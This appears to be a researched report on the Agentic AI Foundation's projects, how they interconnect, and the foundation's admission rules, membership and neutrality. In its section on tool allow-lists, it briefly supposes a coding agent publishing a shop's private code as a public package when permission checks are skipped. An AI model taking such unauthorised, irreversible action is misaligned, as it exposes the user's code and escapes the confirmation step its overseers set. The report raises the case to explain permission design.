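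There is little evidence of adoption. DepScope's *opensandbox*, a page from a service that rates software packages, showed 9,948 weekly downloads of the Python library in April 2026. Automated systems often download the same package for every run, so the number of users was probably much smaller. The README mentions that OpenSandbox is in the CNCF Landscape, a catalogue of software from the Linux Foundation's cloud computing branch, but a listing there doesn't measure use.

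### Comparable products

OpenSandbox has many competitors, and several of them also keep access keys out of the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes handlers that run outside the sandbox and add credentials to outgoing requests. Cloudflare's customers can also set different network rules for each sandbox. Docker sells a sandbox for developers' own computers. Docker's *Architecture* describes a design in which the agent runs in a virtual machine and its outgoing connections pass through a proxy on the host, which applies the network rules and adds credentials.

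NVIDIA's OpenShell does more to check the rules themselves. Before a change to a sandbox's policy takes effect, OpenShell uses formal verification, a mathematical method of checking software, to find risky new access that the change would allow, such as contact with a new host using stored credentials. A person must then review any such access it finds. This helps because a careless rule can make a well-built filter ineffective in any of the products here.

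Some AI developers build their own platforms. TechNode's *DeepSeek details DSec sandbox infrastructure for agent training* (2026) describes a system that the Chinese company DeepSeek designed for large-scale agent training. OpenSandbox is also intended for agent training, as well as everyday coding, browser control and testing. A company that wants a sandbox without running any servers will probably find a hosted service such as E2B or Cloudflare easier. OpenSandbox makes more sense for an organisation that must keep its code on its own machines or wants to be able to replace the server later without rewriting its agents.

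## How the four new projects and the six earlier ones fit together

OpenSandbox gives an agent a place to run code. A company can use the foundation's six earlier projects to connect the agent to tools, models and other agents.

### The six earlier projects

MCP defines how a harness gets a list of a server's tools and calls them. A server can also supply documents and ready-made prompts. A new version in July 2026 removed sessions. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this change helps operators spread requests over many copies of a server.

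AGENTS.md is a Markdown file in a code repository that contains instructions for coding agents on how to build, test and change the project. By December 2025, more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks had adopted it.

goose is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, works with many models and gets extra tools through MCP. It is the only harness among the ten projects.

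Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for giving work to an agent that somebody else runs. That agent's operator publishes an agent card, which lists the agent's abilities, address and login requirements. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) explains that a longer job becomes a task with its own identifier, and that the remote agent can report progress, return files or pause to ask for information.

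agentgateway is a gateway, a program that network traffic passes through so that a company can check, direct and record it. It carries model requests, MCP and A2A traffic, and calls to ordinary web services.

Agent Router is also a gateway, for model requests and MCP tool calls. It routes traffic through Envoy, a long-established network proxy, and was called Envoy AI Gateway until it joined the foundation.

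| Project | Who started it | When it began | When it joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Anthropic | November 2024 | December 2025 |
| AGENTS.md | OpenAI | August 2025 | December 2025 |
| goose | Block | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
| agentgateway | Solo.io, a networking software company | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| A2A | Google | April 2025 | August 2026 |
| Agent Router | Bloomberg and Tetrate, another networking software company | October 2024 | September 2026 |

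The three projects that joined during 2026 already belonged to the Linux Foundation rather than their founders, so joining the Agentic AI Foundation was a move within the Linux Foundation. Google gave it A2A in June 2025, as Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc (2025) announced in *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*, and Solo.io gave it agentgateway that August. Agent Router was part of Envoy, which belongs to the Linux Foundation's cloud computing branch.

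### One library upgrade

Suppose the online shop creates its invoices with a software library, and version 3 of the library renames some functions. The programmer asks goose to upgrade from version 2. With all ten projects in use, the job could go like this:

1. goose reads the shop's AGENTS.md file, which gives the command for running the tests. It also loads a skill for upgrades, which tells the agent to read the release notes first and change one library at a time.
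2. goose sends a request in the Open Responses format to Agent Router, which adds the provider's access key and passes the request to the model.
3. The model calls a tool that fetches the release notes from an MCP server. This call also goes through Agent Router, which checks whether the agent may use the tool.
4. goose creates a sandbox with OpenSandbox, installs version 3 there and runs the tests. Two fail because of a renamed function, so the model corrects the code and runs them again.
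5. goose sends a sample invoice over A2A, through agentgateway, to an agent that belongs to the shop's accountants. That agent reports that the tax number is missing, and the model restores it.

The upgrade doesn't use OpenEnv, but the model's developer may have used it months earlier to train the model on similar repairs.

Three details of this example are doubtful. Agentic AI Foundation's *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF* (2026) describes Agent Router's interface as OpenAI-compatible, which could mean the older Chat Completions format instead of Open Responses. goose would also need an A2A client, which the programmer might have to add as a tool. A small shop would probably not run two gateways, since agentgateway could handle all this traffic alone.

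If the model provider fails halfway through the upgrade, Agent Router can send the request to another provider, using that provider's format and key (Hughberg and Barrera, 2026, *Agent Router*). The upgrade can then continue, though the new provider couldn't read any encrypted reasoning from the old one.

Some of the work needs none of the ten projects. The new version of the library comes from an ordinary package index, git records the changes, and the programmer reviews them before release. She could do the rest of the upgrade without the projects too. Claude Code has built-in tools for editing files and running commands, reads instructions from its own CLAUDE.md file, and can connect directly to Anthropic's API. If she used OpenAI's API and wanted the code to run somewhere else, she could use OpenAI's own containers with a list of permitted domains. The case for the shared projects is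 stronger when a company has several models, agents and suppliers to connect.

### `allowed-tools` and `allowed_tools`

The upgrade skill might include this line in its frontmatter:

```
allowed-tools: Read Bash(pytest *)
```

Under the Agent Skills specification, this field only pre-approves tools, although a programmer could easily think it limits the agent to reading files and running the test program. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* explains that Claude Code runs the listed tools without asking the user until she sends her next message. All the other tools remain available. If the model tried to publish the shop's code as a public package, Claude Code would normally ask her first. But if she had left it running overnight in the mode that skips permission checks, it would probably run the command without asking.

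Open Responses' `allowed_tools` does set a limit, which the server has to enforce. Someone who mistakes it for a list of pre-approvals might include only the file reader, expecting the agent to ask before it uses any other tool. This mistake is safe, but it would stall the upgrade because the server would block every edit and test.

Copying a list of tools from Open Responses into a skill is more dangerous. Suppose the shop lets the model call `publish_package`, but its harness requires a person to confirm each call. If a colleague copies that name into the skill's `allowed-tools` field, the harness may run the calls without confirmation.

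The spelling doesn't reliably show which meaning applies. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library for building agents, has an option spelled `allowed_tools`, as in Open Responses, but this option adds to the rules for automatically approving calls. A skill can pre-approve a single command, such as `pytest`, while Open Responses lists whole functions, so if a harness gives the model one function for running all commands, the server can only permit all of them or none.

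Claude Code has a field that removes tools, `disallowed-tools`, but it isn't part of the Agent Skills standard. Anthropic's website rejects uploaded skills that contain it. That is better than ignoring the field, because the author finds out that the restriction won't work there.

Software that enforces a list can also behave unexpectedly. OpenResponses, a library for the Elixir programming language, rejects calls to unlisted tools and lets the model try again. According to its documentation, it ignores an empty list, so a developer who passes one to block every tool would apparently block none. Setting `tool_choice` to `none` blocks every tool.

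The Agent Router gateway adds another check. It filters MCP tools by the caller's identity, both when an agent lists the tools and when it calls one, so a skill's pre-approval can't unlock a tool that the gateway forbids. But the filter covers only MCP tools reached through the gateway. If the shop blocks an MCP tool for publishing packages, the agent might still publish a package by running a command in its sandbox, unless the sandbox's network rules or a missing access key prevent it.

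### Two gateways

agentgateway and Agent Router have the largest overlap. Both give agents one address for many models and MCP servers, record their calls, and limit spending and access to tools. Their developers mainly disagree about whether AI traffic needs a new kind of proxy.

In *Designing agentgateway*, Sun (2026) explains why Solo.io wrote its own proxy instead of using Envoy. Sun argues that existing proxies weren't designed for problems such as controlling which tools an agent can use. Sun also thinks companies shouldn't have separate gateways for AI and for ordinary services, because they would have to set up logins, rules and records twice.

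Hughberg and Barrera start from the opposite view, that long responses, sudden bursts of requests and failing servers are old problems that Envoy has handled for a decade. They say the new work was mostly translating between providers' formats and counting tokens. Tetrate also recommends using an API gateway for requests that come in to a company's services and a separate AI gateway for requests that go out to models and tools.

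These differences in design are reasonable, but the two projects still do the same job. Tetrate argues that companies don't want a separate gateway for each coding agent, data platform and set of tools, and a company that agrees has to choose between the foundation's two. Agent Router's announcement doesn't mention agentgateway, so it doesn't help with that choice. A company that already runs Envoy will probably find Agent Router easier, while one that needs A2A now has more reason to choose agentgateway. Speed is unlikely to matter much, because 99 per cent of requests in agentgateway's own test took less than 0.2 milliseconds, while a model often takes seconds to answer.

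Agent Router also overlaps with Open Responses, since both let a developer switch models by changing a name in the request. If every provider accepted Open Responses, Agent Router would no longer need to translate, but it would still be useful for managing keys, spending limits and failures.

### Facts, procedures and A2A skills

AGENTS.md and Agent Skills both hold written instructions. CLAUDE.md serves much the same purpose as AGENTS.md, and Anthropic advises moving a section of it into a skill when that section has grown from a fact into a procedure, such as the steps for upgrading a library.

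Moving a procedure into a skill saves space in the context window only until the agent uses the skill. In Claude Code, a skill's instructions stay in the window for the rest of the session once loaded, so in a long session they can take up as much room as the same text in CLAUDE.md. The Agent Skills specification sets no order of precedence between a skill and AGENTS.md. If the two give different test commands, which one the agent runs depends on the harness and the model.

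A2A uses the word "skill" differently, to mean an ability that an agent advertises on its agent card. The accountants' agent might list "check invoices" as a skill without revealing any instructions for doing it. Jones and Blount warn readers not to confuse the two meanings.

They also accept that A2A and MCP can overlap, because a simple A2A skill could be an MCP tool. If the accountants only needed to return "valid" or "invalid", a tool would be enough. A2A suits the job better if their agent may ask for last month's invoice, consult its own records and answer the next day. The choice depends more on whether the other side manages the work itself than on how long the job takes, since MCP now has an extension for long-running calls.

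The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei uses A2A between Celia, its phone assistant, and the agents inside apps. Celia can therefore pass a long job to an app without information about how the app will do it.

### Layers of one stack

The same August post assigned a distinct layer to each of the foundation's five projects at the time: AGENTS.md for instructions, goose for running the agent, MCP for tools, agentgateway for traffic and A2A for communication between agents. Agent Router joined the traffic layer 23 days later, and Agent Skills joined the instructions layer in October.

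The October announcement applied the same description to the four new projects, but it describes no connection between any two of them. The documented connections mostly involve the older projects:

| Connection | Status | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| goose and MCP | Shipped | goose gets extra tools from MCP servers |
| OpenSandbox and MCP | Shipped | An MCP server creates sandboxes for a harness |
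| OpenEnv and MCP | Shipped for some environments | Agents in training call tools through MCP |
| agentgateway, MCP and A2A | Shipped | The gateway carries both kinds of traffic |
| Agent Router and MCP | Shipped | The gateway combines many servers' tools in one list |
| Agent Router and goose | Shipped in a commercial service | goose users log in to Tetrate's hosted version |
| Agent Skills and MCP | Shipped through a separate format | Agent Plugins 1.0 packages skills and MCP servers together |
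| Agent Router and A2A | Planned | Envoy's developers are adding A2A support |
| OpenEnv and OpenSandbox | Possible | OpenSandbox could run an environment's container |
| Agent Skills and OpenSandbox | Possible | A harness could run a skill's scripts in a sandbox |

Most of the shipped connections involve MCP. The projects therefore look more like separate products, many of which support MCP, than like a stack.

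Open Responses is the least connected of the four. Microsoft's *Retrieve a model response* lists an MCP tool and a preview tool for A2A in its version of the Responses API, but the common Open Responses schema has neither. A program that uses either tool relies on a Microsoft addition that other providers may not have.

OpenEnv and OpenSandbox seem the most natural pair, since one packages environments as containers and the other runs containers. But developers can just as easily combine the foundation's projects with outside alternatives. For example, before OpenEnv joined, the foundation's blog introduced Prosus Vending Bench, a simulated vending-machine business for testing agents. It has 22 MCP tools, but its developers packaged it with Harbor, a rival to OpenEnv.

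### Payment, identity and discovery

If the accountants charged for each invoice check, goose would need a way to pay them, because A2A leaves payment to other protocols. Jones and Blount describe a restaurant's agent that orders ingredients from a supplier's agent over A2A. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) sets the form of the checkout, and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) carries proof that somebody authorised the purchase. Neither protocol is one of the foundation's ten projects, but UCP defines how to send its data inside A2A messages.

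The ten projects only partly cover identity. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, A2A has had signed agent cards. The foundation describes these as a way to verify identity, while Jones and Blount say more narrowly that a signature shows nobody has changed the card. A valid card from the accountants' agent wouldn't show the accountants that goose was acting for the shop. For logins, A2A relies on existing web standards such as OAuth, which many websites use to let one service act for a user on another.

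goose also has to find the accountants' agent before it can send anything. A2A fixes the format of the agent card and its usual web address, but it has no global directory. The shop could enter the address by hand or use a public or private catalogue. Slides from a meeting of the IETF, which develops internet standards, propose a larger role for gateways. An agent would prove its identity when it joins a gateway, and gateways would exchange lists of what their agents can do, so that an agent in one organisation could find an agent in another.

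## How the foundation admits and governs a project

The foundation's Technical Committee reviews and votes on project proposals, and its Governing Board gives final approval. These two bodies would decide whether to add a project for payment or identity next.

### From proposal to vote

The owner of a project doesn't have to be a member of the foundation to apply. AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Project Proposals*, the intake page on GitHub, gave these steps in June 2026:

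1. The applicant fills in a form on GitHub. The proposal then appears on a public board, where anyone can follow its progress.
2. The proposal goes into a backlog for triage, an initial sorting.
3. The applicant prepares a presentation with help from the foundation's staff, and the committee reviews the project at one of its meetings.
4. The committee votes and decides which phase the project belongs in.
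5. If more than half of all committee members vote in favour, the proposal goes to the Governing Board.

The committee has eight members, so a project needs five votes no matter how many members attend. An absence therefore has the same effect as a vote against. If six members attend and vote 4 to 2 in favour, the proposal fails because four votes are exactly half of the committee.

When the committee declines a proposal, it gives its reasons in public comments. The applicant can reapply after three months if the project has made tangible progress. Projects that apply too early get a separate label and guidance on what to do before trying again.

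According to AAIF's spring 2026 guide for applicants, the committee wants to see adoption, good code, a healthy group of contributors, and a realistic plan for the next 6 to 12 months. The project should also be able to grow beyond one company.

### The Sandbox phase, Growth and Impact

In June the committee could admit a project only to the Growth or Impact phase. On 1 September, Surtani announced in *Catch Them Early* (2026) that the foundation had added a Sandbox phase below these two. The post describes no change to the voting rule, so a project probably needs the same five votes and the board's approval to enter Sandbox.

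| Phase | What a project needs |
|---|---|
| Sandbox phase | A working implementation, a named and active maintainer, and either early outside interest or a credible case that the project needs to exist |
| Growth | Production use by two unaffiliated organisations, commits (recorded changes to the code) from at least two organisations over six months, and a written growth plan that a sponsor on the committee accepts |
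| Impact | Wide-scale use; the growth plan includes the project's own definition of what Impact would look like for it |

Under the old rules, a project already needed widespread, successful production use to enter Growth. Surtani calls the test for Impact nearly the same sentence. The foundation had copied this strict requirement from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation's cloud computing branch. CNCF began in 2015 with Kubernetes, and its second project was the monitoring program Prometheus. Cloud computing was nearly ten years old by then and established projects were available, whereas Surtani puts the age of agentic AI at about two years.

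MCP, A2A and goose easily met the old admission standard, but many later candidates could not. Surtani's examples include a popular developer tool with a single maintainer and an agent framework whose code comes mostly from the company that started it. The foundation had to reject such projects or interpret Growth more loosely.

Surtani also argues that shared governance is easy to set up early and hard to add later. He cites OpenTracing and OpenCensus, two projects for tracking requests through software, and says that governance, not code, made their merger painful. This is a good reason to agree on rules early. But those projects also overlapped, and a foundation that admits projects before users have settled on one will probably end up with more overlaps, like the one it already has between agentgateway and Agent Router.

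A project in the Sandbox phase is reviewed after six months and must apply for Growth within twelve. If it misses the deadline, the committee opens a discussion about archiving it. Archiving normally leaves the code available but ends active support.

This schedule is tight for a project that depends on one company. Growth requires six months of commits from two organisations. If those months have to be complete when the project applies, the second organisation must start contributing by month 6 (12 − 6). A project that still has contributors from only one company at the six-month check is therefore almost out of time.

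The deadline is fairly soft, though, because a project only has to apply by then, and Surtani doesn't explain what happens if it applies in time and fails. He expects critics to accuse the foundation of collecting projects, and the time limit is his answer. Every year the foundation will publish how many projects it has accepted, promoted and archived. Surtani says that if it has archived none after two years, it is being too conservative. He also says the two-organisation test and the twelve-month limit are judgement calls, and invites people to dispute them.

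Projects in the Sandbox phase get standard infrastructure but no funding, marketing or scanning (presumably automatic checks for security and licence problems). In spring, before this phase existed, the foundation offered its projects paid GitHub and Cloudflare features, an AI coding assistant for maintainers, and data on project health. It is unclear which of these count as standard infrastructure.

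### The phases of the four new projects

The Agentic AI Foundation's October announcement gives no phases, vote counts or transfer terms for the four projects, and the foundation's project list gives no phase for any of its ten projects. The committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone attend as an observer, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026), so the votes may be in the recordings.

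The following is a rough guess at whether the projects meet the published tests. Agent Skills easily meets the test of production use by two unaffiliated organisations, since Anthropic's competitors support the format. Open Responses probably does too, because Databricks and Vercel both offer documented services. In the announcement, Burtenshaw named nine organisations where committee members had built or used OpenEnv, but its documentation still called it experimental in August.

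OpenSandbox has the weakest public evidence of production use. SourcePulse, a site that tracks GitHub projects, counted 11,459 stars when the project was five months old, but stars measure attention, not production use. OpenSandbox is therefore the most likely of the four to be in the Sandbox phase, and Agent Skills the least likely. The tests on commits and growth plans are harder to judge from outside and could change that order.

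The foundation publicised all four projects at its main conference, seven weeks after Surtani wrote that projects in the Sandbox phase would get no marketing. This may mean that all four entered at Growth or above, or that the foundation doesn't count a joint press release as marketing.

### What a contribution transfers

The Agentic AI Foundation is a directed fund, roughly a budget that the Linux Foundation holds for a stated purpose. This is probably why other parts of the Linux Foundation own the projects' assets. Under the Open Responses charter, for example, LF Projects holds the trademarks.

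The foundation's guide for applicants mentions only that accepted projects go through onboarding "to align with Linux Foundation standards". Two sister bodies are more specific. LF Energy's *Project Lifecycle* requires a project to approve a technical charter, transfer its trademarks to the Linux Foundation or LF Projects, and pass a licence scan. It must also give administrator access to its GitHub account and other tools. LF AI & Data asks for neutral ownership of assets such as the trademark, domain or GitHub account, but lets the project's community make the rules for them and manage them. The terms for the four new projects are probably similar:

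| Asset | What normally happens to it |
|---|---|
| Name and logo | The Linux Foundation or LF Projects becomes the owner |
| Web domain and GitHub account | They pass to neutral ownership, and the maintainers go on using them |
| Technical decisions | The maintainers still make them, under a written charter |
| Copyright in existing code | It stays with the people who wrote the code or their employers |
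| The maintainers' jobs | They stay with their employers |

The copyright is of limited importance because an open-source licence already lets everyone use the code. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), reports that the Agent Skills specification and its software have the Apache 2.0 licence. The documentation has a Creative Commons licence that requires credit. Contributors keep their copyright under Apache 2.0, but the permission they give is permanent, so Anthropic couldn't have withdrawn the published specification even before the donation.

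The name is more important. Anyone, including Anthropic, can still publish a changed version of the specification, but the trademark's owner can object if they call it Agent Skills. It is unclear how well trademark law protects such a descriptive name. The new owner also controls the domain, where developers expect to find the official version.

Joining the foundation may hardly change who makes a project's decisions in practice. When Anthropic contributed MCP in December 2025, it promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* that the protocol's governance model would remain the same. But a charter makes governance harder to change later. Even if OpenAI employees hold most of the votes on the Open Responses committee, OpenAI can't rewrite the project's charter without the Linux Foundation's agreement.

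Everyone who spoke for the four projects in October did so as an employee of Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face or Alibaba. According to the foundation's guide, the foundation handles infrastructure and visibility, while the project team keeps doing the work. If Alibaba moved its engineers to another product, the foundation would still have OpenSandbox's name and code but might have few people to maintain the project.

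### Where the four projects stood after the announcement

Open Responses has the clearest legal position, because its charter took effect before the announcement and is public.

In late October, AAIF's website still linked Agent Skills to `anthropics/skills`, a repository in Anthropic's own GitHub account that holds the company's collection of skills. The specification has been in a separate repository, `agentskills/agentskills`, since December 2025, as Willison noted at the time. Anthropic's donation included the project's GitHub account, presumably `agentskills`, so the link was probably a mistake and not a sign that Anthropic had kept the standard. It could still mislead a developer who wants to propose a change to the format.

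OpenEnv has its own coordinating committee, and its repository has been in Hugging Face's GitHub account since June. The October announcement does not mention a new address for the repository or a transfer of the OpenEnv name.

OpenSandbox moved to the `opensandbox-group` account months before it joined the foundation. SourcePulse listed it there in about June, while an entry on the self-assessment site bestpractices.dev has the older `alibaba/OpenSandbox` address. The new name doesn't prove that control changed, since a company can own an account under any name. The Agentic AI Foundation lists open-sandbox.ai as the project's website but doesn't state who owns the domain or the trademark.

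### The board, the committee and the members

Eight companies hold most of the power in the foundation: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It's FOSS, a Linux news site, reported at the launch that they are the foundation's Platinum members. Each has a right to a seat on the Governing Board. The Technical Committee has one representative from each of the same companies, appointed by the board rather than elected by project contributors.

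AAIF's price list from October 2026 has four tiers:

| Tier | Fee for existing Linux Foundation members | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate candidates for a shared board seat, which goes to election |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on the number of employees | Can nominate people for various committees |
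| Associate | Free for approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | No vote and no board seat |

Companies must also belong to the Linux Foundation, and those that don't yet belong pay an additional $5,000 to $20,000. The employee count covers the whole parent group, so a small subsidiary of a large company pays the large company's rate. Platinum membership is limited to eight members and is marked as unavailable, so no other company can currently buy a guaranteed seat.

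David Nalley of AWS has chaired the board since February 2026. AAIF's *Governing Board* listed eight people in July, including Zhong Wu of Shopify, who represents the Gold members, and a treasurer from Google. Nobody from Block was listed, perhaps because Block's seat was vacant. AAIF's list of Technical Committee members did include a Block representative. Anthropic's representative chairs that committee, and Microsoft's is co-chair.

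Contributing a project does not give a company membership or a board seat. Anthropic and OpenAI already had seats on both bodies when they contributed their projects. Alibaba is a Gold member, according to AAIF's news index, but it got that status by joining, not by contributing OpenSandbox. Hugging Face was not on either body's list in July. The intake page has no rule requiring committee members to recuse themselves from votes on their own company's projects, which bears on the foundation's claim to neutrality.

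Membership has grown quickly:

| Date | Members |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 49 |
| 24 February 2026 | 146 |
| 18 May 2026 | 190 |
| 22 October 2026 | More than 300 |

The launch figure is the sum of the 8 Platinum, 18 Gold and 23 Silver members that It's FOSS counted. The later figures come from AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 97 New Members* (2026), Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) and AAIF's *Agentic AI Foundation Surpasses 300 Members in Less Than One Year* (2026).

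Going by those announcements, the foundation has at least 50 Gold members, if none has left: 18 joined at the launch, 18 in February, 4 in May, then Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo, and 7 in October. At list prices, the Gold members would pay $10 million (50 × $200,000) and the Platinum members $2.8 million (8 × $350,000). Yet in July the Gold members shared one board seat, while the Platinum members were entitled to eight.

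Member companies from every tier, with or without a seat, can join the working groups that the board set up for subjects such as identity, security and agentic commerce. There were seven groups in February. Under the October price list, even a Silver member can chair one. The groups send proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, which decide what to do with them.

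## Does foundation ownership keep a project neutral?

The purpose of these rules is neutrality. In the October announcement from the Agentic AI Foundation, Surtani described the foundation's job as giving people one place to build shared standards, "with no single company controlling the outcome". The argument for handing over a project has four steps:

1. A company that owns a project can change it, restrict it or close it whenever it likes.
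2. A foundation takes that power away.
3. Once control is shared, rival companies are willing to help develop the project.
4. Users therefore get a standard they can depend on.

Surtani bases much of this on his time as head of open source at Block. In *Who Keeps It Open?*, his slides for a June 2026 talk, he says that goose had a permissive licence, but one company still owned its trademarks and roadmap, and other people wouldn't risk their businesses on it. In his October keynote, Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, put more weight on the later steps. Vaughan-Nichols reported that Gilbert wants a set of agent software under shared governance that every company can use and share. Among the contributors, Xiaobin Xu of Alibaba said that no single company should define OpenSandbox's future, and Soria Parra said that the donation would let anyone who builds with skills shape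 what comes next.

All these people work for the foundation or one of its members, so their argument needs outside evidence. Surtani's main example is a comparison of two Google projects, Android and Kubernetes. Both are open source, but Google gave only Kubernetes to a foundation, and now even Amazon contributes to it. Surtani calls the foundation a referee and considers it the only difference between the two cases, but there are others. Most phone makers also want Google's app store, which isn't open source, while Kubernetes runs on servers that belong to its users or their cloud providers.

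### What an open licence already protects

An open-source licence limits the owner's power over a project because it lets anyone copy the code and develop it under another name, as a fork. If Alibaba had kept OpenSandbox and put later versions under a stricter licence, the online shop could have kept using the last open version, and other companies could have continued developing it.

Such licence changes do happen. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that software vendors had moved to non-open licences since 2018. Three of the resulting forks have become well known, and Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, gives their dates:

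| Original project | Licence change | Fork | Launch of the fork | First owner of the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | 3 February 2021 | OpenSearch | 12 April 2021 | Amazon |
| Terraform | 10 August 2023 | OpenTofu | 5 September 2023 | Linux Foundation |
| Redis | 20 March 2024 | Valkey | 28 March 2024 | Linux Foundation |

Valkey took eight days and OpenTofu took 26. The companies behind Elasticsearch and Redis later added an open-source licence again, perhaps partly because users could switch to alternatives.

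Still, a fork needs people who are able and willing to maintain it. MongoDB's licence change in 2018 didn't lead to a fork. In OpenTofu's first year, 31 people at 11 companies made at least five changes each, and none of them had contributed to Terraform before. Valkey had an easier start, because 22 of its 52 regular contributors had already worked on Redis.

A foundation also protects what a fork can't copy, which is the project's name, its official version and the right to decide what goes into the next version. These matter more for a format like Agent Skills than for a program like OpenSandbox. A company can run its own fork of OpenSandbox even if nobody else does, but a fork of Agent Skills would be of little use until harness makers supported it, and they would probably follow whichever version had the familiar name.

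### Control after a transfer

A foundation can own a project while the previous owner's employees keep running it. For example, Meta handed PyTorch, a software framework for building neural networks, to a new foundation under the Linux Foundation in September 2022. *Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, 2025) found that in July 2024 only Meta employees could approve changes to the official code. The reason was technical, since the public code mirrored a version inside Meta, but outside contributors still depended on Meta's staff.

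A company can also withdraw things that the foundation never owned. Foster recommends neutral foundations but gives Linkerd, which manages network traffic between programs, as a counterexample. Linkerd belongs to CNCF, but its sponsoring company, Buoyant, put the ready-to-run stable releases behind a paywall while the rest of the project stayed open. Alibaba could do something similar with tested builds of OpenSandbox, because a foundation can't make a company keep working for free.

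Large companies pay $350,000 a year for a guaranteed seat on the foundation's board. Defenders of this model usually argue that Linux Foundation bodies keep funding separate from technical decisions. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes this separation at LF AI & Data, where the foundation handles funding, marketing and licence compliance, and developers keep technical control of their projects.

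The rules inside each project largely support this reply. Only maintainers vote on the Open Responses specification, and MCP reserves no seats for companies. But funding and technical decisions are linked when the foundation chooses its projects. At LF AI & Data, the council that votes on new projects includes people from existing projects as well as from the top-paying companies. The Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-paying members hold all the seats on its Technical Committee. They can't buy a change to a specification, but they could refuse to admit a project that competes with one of their own.

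Money also affects neutrality indirectly, because someone has to pay the maintainers. In *The Shifting Power Dynamics in Open Source* (2025), Foster points out that even forks, which shift power towards contributors, often rely on large cloud companies paying employees to work on them.

Surtani's slides also include a promise of a foundation that "no single government" can take away from its users, but no explanation of how this would work. The Linux Foundation is an American organisation and has to follow American law, wherever a project's contributors live.

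### MCP since December 2025

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has been with the foundation from the start, so it has one of the longest records to check. Under MCP's governance rules, seats belong to individuals, who keep them if they change jobs. The proposal that introduced these rules says decisions should put the protocol ahead of corporate interests. However, the rules don't limit how many maintainers can work for the same company.

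The two Lead Maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, both work for Anthropic. They can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who steer the specification. The core group has eight members, including the two leads. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* also lists Peter Alexander as an Anthropic employee, so at least three of the eight work for the company. Clare Liguori works for AWS and Nick Cooper for OpenAI.

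Changing the rules takes two-thirds of the core group, or six of eight votes, and the approval of LF Projects. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change, so the other six members couldn't call a vote to abolish the veto even if they all wanted to. A Model Context Protocol document on roles reserves the lead position for the project's founders and their successors. Delimarsky became a Lead Maintainer in April 2026, when he was already at Anthropic.

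Anthropic therefore gave up less control over MCP than the word "donation" suggests. It no longer owns the project and can no longer change the governance rules without LF Projects, but its employees can still overrule everyone else in day-to-day decisions. mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026* lists the hierarchy of maintainers, the proposal process and the schedule of decisions among what stayed the same, as Anthropic had promised in December 2025.

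MCP is also a poor test of whether shared control attracts rivals, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had all adopted it by the day the foundation launched, while Anthropic still owned it. Liguori joined the core group four months later. This may be a sign of wider participation, but one appointment is weak evidence. In an April 2026 Model Context Protocol post, Soria Parra valued Liguori's experience of running agents for large numbers of developers and mentioned her work on how servers could start tasks or report events unprompted.

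It is hard to tell which companies' proposals have been accepted, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) identifies them by number and not by company. Even a count by employer could mislead. Delimarsky, who co-wrote the rules on authorisation, worked for Microsoft before he joined Anthropic, so anyone assigning his proposals to either company would need to know their dates.

The content of the July 2026 version gives some indirect evidence. Earlier versions began each connection with an exchange of messages that set up a session, so a company running many copies of a server had to send each client back to the same copy or share session data among them. According to a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, six proposals together removed this requirement, so any copy can now answer any request. This especially helps companies that host servers for many customers,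 such as AWS and Cloudflare. It doesn't prove that they drove the change, since Anthropic also connects to many servers.

The release contained breaking changes, so some existing programs needed new code. For users who want a dependable standard, the most encouraging part is a new rule that features must be announced for removal at least 12 months before they are removed. A public list shows which features are on the way out. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that MCP previously had no formal policy and could change without warning. The foundation's comparison lists three candidates for removal: a way for clients to tell servers which folders they can use, a way for servers to request text from the client's model, and a logging function.

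A company could adopt such a rule for a project it owned outright. A foundation could add some assurance that the company won't drop the rule when it becomes inconvenient. In MCP's case that assurance is limited, because Anthropic's two Lead Maintainers can veto other maintainers' decisions. They also signed the latest plan for the protocol, although *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) credits the Core Maintainers and working groups with developing it.

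### PyTorch before and after

PyTorch offers a better test of the third step, because its licence stayed the same when its governance changed. Yue and Nagle studied 4,138 contributors from April 2020 to September 2023. They treated the six months before October 2022 separately, because Meta had started to discuss the move privately with a few companies in that period. The table gives the share of each group's contributors who added code in an average month, calculated from the study's estimates:

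| Group | Before | During private talks | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside companies | 11.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Outside companies that make chips | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| People with no known company | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

After the move, the chip makers' share rose by about 103 per cent, and the share for outside companies as a whole rose by about 35 per cent. Yue and Nagle report smaller increases, of 47 and 26 per cent, because they divide by the later figure instead of the earlier one. The chip makers' rise is statistically significant when compared with the people who had no known company, but the rise for outside companies as a whole isn't.

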